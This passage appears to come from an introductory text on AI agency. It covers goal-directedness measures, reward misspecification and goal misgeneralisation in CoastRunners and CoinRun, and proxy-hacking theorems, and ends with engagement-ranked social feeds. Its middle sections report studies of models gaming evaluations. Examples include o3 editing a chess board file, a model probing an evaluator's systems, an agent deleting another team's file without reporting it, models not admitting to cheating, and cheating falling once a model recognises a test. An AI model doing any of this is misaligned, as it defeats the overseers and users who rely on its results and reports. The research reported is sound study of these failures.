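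where G is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the agent descriptions, and D is the same average over the device descriptions. An explanation flexible enough to fit almost any behaviour makes each particular behaviour improbable, so it loses to a simpler one that fits equally well.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent descriptions had only four possible goals, one for each balloon. The device descriptions were fixed rules based on the triangle's last move and whatever was directly in front of it, and more than 100 trillion such rules are possible. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the natural logarithm of the probability was −11.31 for agents and −18.16 for devices. The difference is 6.85, so the odds that the triangle was an agent were roughly 940 to 1 (e^6.85).

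The formula also classified a triangle as an agent when it wandered for 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away. It classified a triangle that followed the walls as almost certainly a device, even though an onlooker might say that the triangle wanted to avoid them. A triangle that moved at random was classified as a device with probability 0.92. The formula allows only these two classifications, although neither kind of description predicted the random triangle's moves well.

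Orseau and colleagues describe the thermostat as "on the knife edge", because the device description, "heat when it is cold", and the agent description, "keep the room near 20 degrees", are about equally simple. Their test can also count a frozen policy, one that no longer learns, as an agent. For example, one part of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, picks strong moves without looking ahead. Describing it as a device would take a huge list of numbers, but describing it as an agent only requires stating the goal of winning.

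Kenton and colleagues object that this approach is based only on what a system actually does, and so could wrongly classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. It also has little behaviour to analyse when the system makes a single choice between two options.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the verdict with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. For tasks made up of successive decisions, it is

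score = the maximum over β of the average of Σ [ln P(action | goal, β) − ln(1/n)]

The sum runs over the decisions, and n is the number of options at each. The number β represents how reliably the system pursues the goal, where zero means it acts at random. For each level of success, the observer assumes the most random policy that would achieve it, to avoid assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and competence.

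Suppose a mouse on dry ground can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1, so the predicted probability of going towards it is e^β / (e^β + e^−β). Setting β to ln 2 gives 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8, which matches the mouse's behaviour. The average logarithm of the prediction is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, about −0.50. A random guess gives ln 0.5, about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference between the two, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and one that moved at random would score 0.

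A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's position. Similarly, the thermostat always switches on in a cold room, and with a working heater that earns 0.69 for the goal of warming the room. After the landlord installs the cooling unit, switching on is always the wrong choice, yet the score is still 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such cases a minus sign. Even then, the score would describe behaviour only under the measured conditions, whereas the causal test examines what would happen if those conditions changed.

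MacDermott and colleagues object that the causal test's result depends on which variables the modeller labels as mechanisms. The test detects an agent in one causal diagram of the mouse and none in another, although the two diagrams describe essentially the same situation.

Their score depends on how one describes the goal. In one experiment, a simulated agent crossed a windy grid by the best possible route. It scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square but only 18.9 when any of four squares would do, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying. The researchers then had a program search for the goal that best predicted the same behaviour, and the score rose to 35.4. The agent always headed for the nearest of the four squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than its actual goal did.

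Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that the same behavior can fit several goals. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want cheese, this particular piece of cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that goal-directedness scores show how well a formal model fits a system and cannot objectively measure a goal.

Some of their other examples are less damaging. They argue that in a maze without cheese, a mouse looking for cheese is indistinguishable from one wandering at random. The mouse scores zero, which is reasonable if zero means the behaviour provides no evidence either way. Two mice racing for the same cheese are a harder case, because each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. AI agents that work alongside people and other agents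 pose the same difficulty.

### Does the answer depend on where the lines are drawn?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that measuring a system's agency first requires making some choices, which they call a reference frame. They start from four conditions based on Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's account: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal.

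Each condition requires the observer to make a choice. When a person feels their way with a stick, the observer can draw the boundary at the hand or at the tip of the stick. An observer could say that a broken thermostat that always gives the same setting has that setting as its goal, and any behaviour is consistent with a goal that ranks all outcomes equally. The observer must also decide whether a system adapts when its output changes or only when the rule that produces the output changes.

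Kenton and colleagues had already accepted that their test's labels depend on which variables the modeller includes, and they illustrated this with a thermometer. If the modeller includes the blueprint, the finished thermometer and the accuracy of its readings, the test labels the blueprint a decision and accuracy the goal. It labels the thermometer the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, and the goal if the modeller leaves out accuracy instead.

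Abel and colleagues give a philosophical argument and say that a formal proof is still to come. They make a good case that a verdict on agency requires a frame, but it does not follow that the choice of frame is arbitrary, as they claim. A car's speed also depends on a frame, yet the police can measure it once everyone agrees to use the road. Similarly, two people who agree on the variables in the mouse experiment should get the same result. The three descriptions of the thermometer are also compatible, since in each of them somebody designed it for a purpose. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that one might choose between frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour.

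Where we draw the boundary can affect an investigation. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, the goal came from another AI agent, not a human. If we draw the boundary around one agent that joined in, its goal came from outside, much like an instruction, but if we draw it around the whole group, the goal arose inside. An engineer deciding which messages to block needs the first boundary, while someone investigating whether the developer's system can produce harmful goals needs the second.

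### Measurements of language models

Researchers still have no agreed mathematical definition of a goal or a belief that applies to AI systems, so they use stand-ins. One is METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds about half the time. *Math for AI safety* points out that this measure tracks agency without specifying what a goal is. It also doesn't separate a model's ability from its effort.

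Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. Their measure is

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. If random choices would give 15 cm on average, full use of its abilities would give 18 cm, and the model reaches 17 cm, it scores 2/3. The researchers estimated full ability by testing each skill separately, such as measuring a block, and then simulating how well a model with those skills would do on the whole task.

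The tests covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs per task at each of three difficulty levels. No model clearly used its full ability on the tasks that involved measuring blocks. The measurements were noisy, and the models had the information that repeating them would help, but every model took fewer when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so. Three of its readings were over 10 cm, the height of the tallest possible block. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

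The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025, mostly on models from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how goal-directed current models are. The method also measures only how directed a model is towards the goal in its prompt. A model trained to give short answers or finish quickly may stop measuring because it is pursuing that other goal rather than because it lacks one.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model with downloadable weights, find its way through 300 grids, ten times each. It chose the best move less often as the grids grew larger and had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding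 to the task rather than to how a particular grid looked.

In another test, the model had to fetch a key to get past a locked door, and it succeeded in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. This was much like the mouse experiments, because collecting the key was no longer useful. The model now picked it up in 17% of runs, so it had mostly been treating the key as a means to an end. But the key still attracted it somewhat, since 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of those runs, compared with 75.5% on identical grids without a key.

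Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small programs designed to extract information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves broadly agreed with this map. The model's activity contained more about the layout and later moves before it wrote out its reasoning, and mainly reflected the next move afterwards. Probes can help distinguish a model that has misread the grid from one that has read it correctly and headed somewhere other than the goal. However, a probe's success does not prove that the model uses the information.

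### Testing an agent already in use

Suppose a language-model agent assigned to tidy an inbox has archived an unread letter from a hospital, and its user wants to know why. What she can find out depends on how much access she has.

If she had only a log of its actions, she could use the comparison that Orseau and colleagues propose to test whether a goal explains the log better than a simple rule such as "archive anything older than a week". The test would consider only the goals she thought to include, and it could not separate goals that lead to the same actions. An agent trying to put messages where they belong might behave identically for months to one trying to reduce the number of unread messages.

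If she could run a copy of the agent on a test inbox, she could use the causal test to tell those two goals apart. She would change the inbox so that archiving no longer lowers the unread count. If the agent then stopped archiving unread letters, it was probably trying to lower the count. If it carried on, she would learn less, because it might not have noticed the change. Researchers have done related experiments on Anthropic's Claude by resampling, which means restarting a recorded run many times from the same point. She could also use the test inbox to calculate MacDermott and colleagues' score for each goal she suspected, but a low score would not rule out a goal she hadn't considered.

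She could use Everitt and colleagues' measure to see how fully the agent applies its abilities to the job it was given. A high score would not be entirely reassuring, since they note that excessive goal-directedness is a precondition for using unsafe means to reach a goal.

None of these behavioural tests can rule out the possibility that an agent is behaving well because it has recognised the test. Probes might help, but they require access to the model's internal activity, which customers of a closed commercial product do not have, so the developer would have to run them.

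## A racing boat and a coin collector: how trained agents acquire the wrong goal

Tests for agency can help show which goal a machine is pursuing, but not how it acquired that goal. For agents trained by reward, the standard examples come from two video games. The engineers rewarded the wrong thing in CoastRunners, whereas the CoinRun agent learned to pursue something else even though it was rewarded for the right thing.

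### The boat in the lagoon

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game. Most players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards no points for progress along the course, only for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI included the game in an internal benchmark of racing ability, assuming that a high score would reflect a good race, and trained an agent to maximise the score.

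OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. Even so, it scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally.

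Like the robot vacuum, the boat passes the causal test for agency only if its training process is included. Its behaviour departed from what people wanted when the engineers turned "win the race" into "maximise the game's score". They could correct the mistake because they watched the boat. Anyone who saw only the benchmark result would have concluded that it raced better than people.

DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward, a reward given along the way to make a distant goal easier to learn. Without shaping, an agent that earns nothing until the finish line may take a very long time to reach it even once. But shaping can change which strategy is best unless the reward is "potential-based", meaning that each move earns the change in some fixed measure of position, adjusted for discounting. If the boat gained a point for each metre it moved towards the finish and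 lost a point for each metre it fell back, a full circle would earn nothing, whereas hitting the targets earned points on every lap.

OpenAI also suggested having the agent imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish the race. People could rate the agent's attempts, and OpenAI thought that a very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the circling. An agent could also infer a common-sense reward from many similar games. But if most racing games give only a small penalty for leaving the road, the agent might conclude that leaving the road matters little even where the stakes are higher.

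### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes CoinRun, a simple platform game that researchers built to test how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. A character starts at the far left, a single coin lies at the far right, and hitting any obstacle in between is fatal. A level ends when the character dies or gets the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. Only the coin earns a reward, so the reward function matches what the designers want.

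In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin gave a reward of 10 and always lay against the wall at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random reachable places, the agents still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

In every training level, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward. Langosco and colleagues expect agents in this position to learn whichever goal is simpler or gives more frequent signs of progress, and going right is simpler than recognising a coin.

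An agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident, which makes the results easy to misread. *CoinRun* (2023), a replication that used 100,000 levels and 200 million time steps of training, found that the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference might only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. When the trained agent missed the coin, it kept going right without turning back.

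The agent might also have learned to head for the end wall rather than to go right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The training method uses a "critic" to estimate how much reward to expect from each situation. The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, whether or not a coin was there. Although the policy learns from these estimates, the policy and the critic had learned different stand-ins for the coin.

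This failure differs from ordinary incompetence. Langosco and colleagues measured the difference in a small grid world, using Orseau, McGill and Legg's formula for telling agents from devices. A policy that headed for the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, compared with only 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when its starting position changed. Langosco and colleagues argue that the first failure may be more dangerous, because a system that pursues the wrong goal skilfully can do more damage than an incompetent one.

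They found the same pattern in other games. One agent earned its reward by opening chests, which required keys. It had trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, it went out of its way to collect every key, although half were useless. Another agent had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. It's hard to call that choice wrong, because nothing in its training had shown whether colour or shape mattered.

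### Why the remedies differ

Checking an agent's score on its training reward function can distinguish the two failures. The boat races badly but scores very well, while the coin collector scores badly once the coin's position changes. Strange behaviour with a high score therefore suggests misspecification, and strange but competent behaviour with a low score suggests goal misgeneralisation.

The boat needs a different reward. Longer training would only make it better at circling, and circling would still earn more reward than racing on any new course with a similar lagoon.

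Changing the reward does not correct the coin collector's goal. If the coin were worth 1,000 instead of 10, running right would still collect it in every training level. A penalty for running past the coin would never apply, because in training the coin is always at the end. The agent needs training levels in which running right does not always collect the coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

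Correcting a wrong goal sometimes takes more varied training. Langosco and colleagues also trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, and it kept relying on location until they had spread the cheese over quite a large region. Engineers must also know which feature to vary. The CoinRun levels already differed in layout and obstacles, and from that variety the agent learned to run and jump well but not to seek the coin. Only whoever chose the training levels could have corrected this, since a player who watched the finished agent run past a coin could not retrain it.

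Researchers now use the terms loosely. "Reward hacking" usually means earning a high reward by exploiting flaws in the measure of success, as the boat did. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists goal misgeneralisation among synonymous or closely related concepts. Anyone who treats the two as synonyms is liable to spend months trying to improve a reward function that was already correct.

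### What an incomplete proxy costs

The CoastRunners score left out finishing the race, and most proxies leave out something. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when such an omission makes people worse off. In their model, people value several attributes of the world and prefer more of each, but the machine's proxy counts only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, and the machine keeps improving the proxy for as long as it can.

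Suppose a household robot divides 10 hours a week between cleaning (x) and cooking (y). The family's real benefit is √x + √y, so each extra hour of either task is worth less than the one before. The manufacturer measures only cleaning, so the proxy is x.

| Cleaning (x) | Cooking (y) | Proxy score | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
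| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

If the robot starts with 2 hours of cleaning, pursuing the proxy helps the family at first, so an early trial would have made the proxy look excellent. Real value peaks at 4.47, when the robot spends 5 hours on each task, then falls to 3.16 as the proxy score doubles. Moving the last hour to cleaning adds only 0.16 through cleaner floors but loses 1 through missed meals.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem shows that if the machine settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy has fallen to its minimum. The proof is that if any cooking remained, the robot could raise its score by swapping a little of it for cleaning, so it would not yet have settled.

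In the household, the loss stops at 3.16 because cooking can't fall below zero hours. The second theorem gives the conditions under which every incomplete proxy can cause unlimited loss. First, for any level of value, however low, the achievable states that reach it must lie within finite bounds, so that pushing one attribute ever further eventually brings value below that level. Second, the neglected attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition fails if gains in one attribute fully make up for losses in another. If value were x + y and y could go negative, as a bank balance can, then moving from 5 and 5 to 1,005 and −995 would leave the total at 10.

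The model fits the boat fairly well, with time as the shared resource, because the time it spends in the lagoon is lost to racing. It also fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example, a content feed whose objective includes advertising revenue but not community well-being. It fits less well where the proxy and the neglected attribute improve together, or where the machine stops early.

They recommend changing the proxy over time. Someone who checked the robot when it reached 5 and 5 could start counting cooking instead, and even at 8 and 2 the family would be no worse off than at the start. But she would have to know how much cooking is getting done, and designers often leave an attribute out because they can't measure it.

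### When is a proxy safe?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether any proxy could rule out such losses altogether. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the total reward a policy can expect. In words, switching from π to π′ improves the proxy score but makes the real result worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

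Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. If the robot's only options for each room are to clean it or leave it, a proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one.

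That safety disappears once the robot can act at random, as policies in training usually do. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. The first scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, while the second scores 0.9 but is worth 1.9, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in every environment. If the robot can choose any policy, including randomized ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the robot does each thing in each situation. If the proxy's weights rank policies differently from the true reward's, and neither reward is constant across policies, some small change in those frequencies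 will raise the expected proxy reward and lower the expected true reward.

Useful unhackable proxies exist when the list of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this result with the correction that it holds if the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each situation, do not all lie on a single line.

Under this very strict definition, one bad pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the loss is tiny and training would never move from one policy to the other. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens their practical conclusion that engineers should treat a learned reward function as an aid to training rather than a specification to maximise.

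*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to what an engineer would worry about. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this is less strict than the definition of Skalse and colleagues. If the household robot's base policy is 2 hours of cleaning and 8 of cooking, it can pass the peak in true reward at 5 hours of each, and hacking begins only beyond 8 hours of cleaning and 2 of cooking. The drawback is that a bad enough base policy makes almost any result look acceptable.

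Neither definition would flag CoinRun, where the reward in the program and the reward people wanted were the same.

### Cheating by current models

The boat found its lagoon by trial and error, but a language-model agent can read its instructions, inspect the files around it and work out a shortcut on the first attempt. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies risky AI behaviour, told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they couldn't beat. Ward (2026) recounts in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that OpenAI's o3 won no games fairly and hacked its environment in 88% of runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs. The instruction to win didn't mention legal moves, but most people would have understood that they had to play by the rules.

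The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in tests where models had to break into a simulated computer system within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an action as cheating if it is a shortcut to the goal that is out of scope or against the rules. Every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter as well as ability. In one test, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, and set off a security alert.

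When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI also found cases where a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took it anyway.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 62.8%, and that the seven lowest rates all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models.

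These percentages include more than attempts to fool a scorer. Faisal describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a software file store shared by several teams. The agent did what its user asked by deleting a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and it finished without reporting this.

A low cheating rate could mean that a model rarely cheats, or that it rarely cheats when it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the line made little difference (57% against 53%). This was a quick experiment on a single task, and it doesn't show that Gray Swan's figures are too low. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which prevents models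 from memorising them but not from guessing that they are tests.

### Where the cheating comes from

Much of the cheating probably starts with the kind of mistake OpenAI made with the boat, repeated across thousands of training tasks. Developers train models on coding problems and reward them when automatic tests pass. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on one such model, describes 305 fixes across 114 collections of training environments during a single training run. In one environment, the feedback included the names of hidden tests. In another, the model could look up the correct repair in the project's version history.

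*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a model that was supposed to repair a bug in a testing tool, but installed a published version of the tool and inspected its code. NIST, the US standards institute, calls such cases solution contamination, because the agent uses information it would not have in the realistic setting. MiMo's developers responded by using a separate "hack agent" to look for exploits, closing the ones it found and running it again until it found none. This is a systematic version of watching the racing boat, but it catches only exploits the hack agent can find. Anthropic, whose models had acted recklessly in pursuit of a task, has also renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misaligned behaviour, which conflicts with what developers and users intend.

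Modern models can present the same ambiguity as CoinRun. During training, doing what the user wants and doing what the grader rewards usually lead to the same action, much as getting the coin and going right did. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested which of these a model had learned in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They trained two copies of the model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, graders preferred a certain coding style and users or developers preferred the opposite. The other set reversed these preferences. If each copy then wrote code in the style it believed graders preferred, the model was following the grader.

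They applied this test to successive versions of o3 from a training run without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, while their response to other authorities changed little. In another test, the model had promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept the promise much more in a late version than in an early one.

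Højmark and colleagues distinguish this reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model can cheat out of habit, such as by always skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about the grader. A reward-seeker can behave perfectly as long as it predicts that good behaviour will earn reward. Varied training may help less with a reward-seeker than it did with the coin collector. CoinRun levels with the coin away from the right-hand end still reward the agent for reaching the coin, but when a training task sets the user's wishes against the grader's criteria, the reward always goes to meeting the criteria.

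### Whether cheating spreads

Cheating on coding tests is more serious if it leads to other harmful behaviour. An earlier controlled study by Anthropic investigated how gaming a specification could, in principle, lead to more concerning behaviour. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that models that learned to cheat in realistic coding environments also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

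Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect on a smaller scale. They trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. The instructions hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test ran. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time. They then behaved worse in unrelated situations, including ones where they could blackmail someone to stop the introduction of a monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking securities law. Models trained on a repaired version of the same problems, which therefore never learned to cheat, showed no such change.

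An addition to the instructions largely prevented the spread by telling the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The model still cheated, but it scored about as well on the other evaluations as models that had never learned to cheat. The reward was the same with and without the addition, so what the model learned from cheating seems to have depended on whether the instructions presented cheating as misconduct.

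Jose and Stastny then tried to instil that attitude in advance by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. The model's answers came to favour reward hacking, even when challenged. But once it had learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had learned to cheat without this preparation. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. A model's answers about cheating are therefore a poor guide to how learning to cheat will affect it.

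This evidence comes from one fairly old model and one small set of problems, with hints that pointed the model towards the cheats. Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, which found no measurable benefit from telling models that cheating was acceptable. There is now good evidence that cheating can spread to other behaviour, but it is less certain how to stop this.

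Cheating can also pass from one agent to another without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% among those that had seen an empty record.

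Rejecting the cheat only partly prevented other agents from cheating. Most agents copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A supervisor who finds a cheat in a shared record may therefore need to both reject it and remove it before other agents read it.

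## Social media feeds: engagement as a stand-in for what people want

Most social media feeds order posts by the engagement they are likely to attract, such as likes, replies, shares and time spent looking. Engagement is a proxy for what people want to see. Like the household robot's count of cleaning hours, it leaves things out, but it also includes things it shouldn't, such as replies from people disgusted by a post.

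### How a feed ranks posts

X, formerly Twitter, has published the code for its "For You" feed. As X describes it, the program collects posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the platform. A neural network then estimates how likely this user is to like each post, reply to it, share it and so on. The program multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals:

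score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + …

The weights X gives to likes, replies and other actions determine what its feed favours, and X changes them often. In 2023, a reply that the post's author answered was worth 75 retweets, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by New York University's research centre CSMaP. X published its working weights on 13 August 2026. Copying a link to a post was then worth 40 likes, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the code from early December, the user Mick lists 0.708 points for a like, 20 for a reply between people who follow each other, and −55.72 for pressing "not interested".

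Suppose a user and two of her friends all follow each other. One friend posts a photo of his garden, and the other posts an angry attack on a politician. With invented probabilities and Mick's weights, the scores are:

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P("not interested") | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden photo | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.29 |
| Political attack | 5% | 4% | 0.5% | 0.56 |

She is four times as likely to like the photo, but the attack ranks first because she might argue with it. If the chance that she presses "not interested" rose from 0.5% to 1%, the attack would score 0.28 and the photo would rank first.

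X has tried to correct for some of this. It now labels posts that seem meant to draw replies, and says it does not count predicted replies when ranking those posts. Mick could not confirm this because one switch is missing from the public code. In October 2026, X's owner, Elon Musk, said the company was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading a post (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*, 2026). Finishing a post may be better evidence of interest than replying to it, but people also finish reading things that upset them.

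### A weak kind of agent

A feed ranker takes in a user's history, acts by choosing what she sees, and has an objective, the weighted score. Her reactions are added to the history it uses next time, so it meets Franklin and Graesser's condition that an agent's actions affect what it senses later. But it hardly plans, because the published formula covers only her reaction to each post, not how she might feel about politics next year. By the causal test, the ranker counts as an agent only together with the process that retrains it on new reactions.

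In the legal sense of "agent", the ranker acts for its principal, the company, which typically earns money from advertising and gains when people stay longer. A feed that keeps a user scrolling past midnight may therefore be doing what the company wants.

People see very few of a feed algorithm's decisions. In an experiment described below, 9,386 people saw 196 million posts and comments on three platforms in six months. A reviewer who spent one second on each would need more than six years without sleep. Staff can set the algorithm's weights in advance and study the totals afterwards, but nobody approves individual rankings. Users see only the posts the algorithm selects. In July 2026 X fixed a fault that may have filled feeds with posts from accounts people did not follow, according to MediaPost's *X* (2026). Users could notice posts from strangers, but could hardly tell whether they were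 there by mistake.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

A person who follows angry accounts will see angry posts however the feed sorts them. To separate the ranking's effect from the user's choice of accounts, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared two feeds for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from the user's ranked feed. At the same time, the researchers used Twitter's API to request the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The participants then answered questions about each tweet, in random order.

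The differences below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings vary among tweets in the chronological feed. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a rise of 0.47 would move an average tweet above about 68% of the tweets in that feed.

| Participants' ratings | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
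| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The ranked feed also made readers slightly happier (+0.12). Overall, they slightly preferred its tweets to those in the chronological feed, but they were less inclined to want the political tweets it selected. Twitter's own experiments had nevertheless found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed.

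Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted. They scored each of a user's roughly 20 tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. These tweets expressed more happiness, less anger and less partisanship than those in the ranked feed. But partisanship fell almost entirely because the new feed contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It had less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards the other. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, they avoided most of this problem.

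The simulation had only 20 tweets to reshuffle, and the engagement ranking had picked about half of them, so it may have had few civil tweets from opponents to choose from. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, labelled the same tweets and gave similar results on their tone, which makes it less likely that readers had misjudged their opponents' anger.

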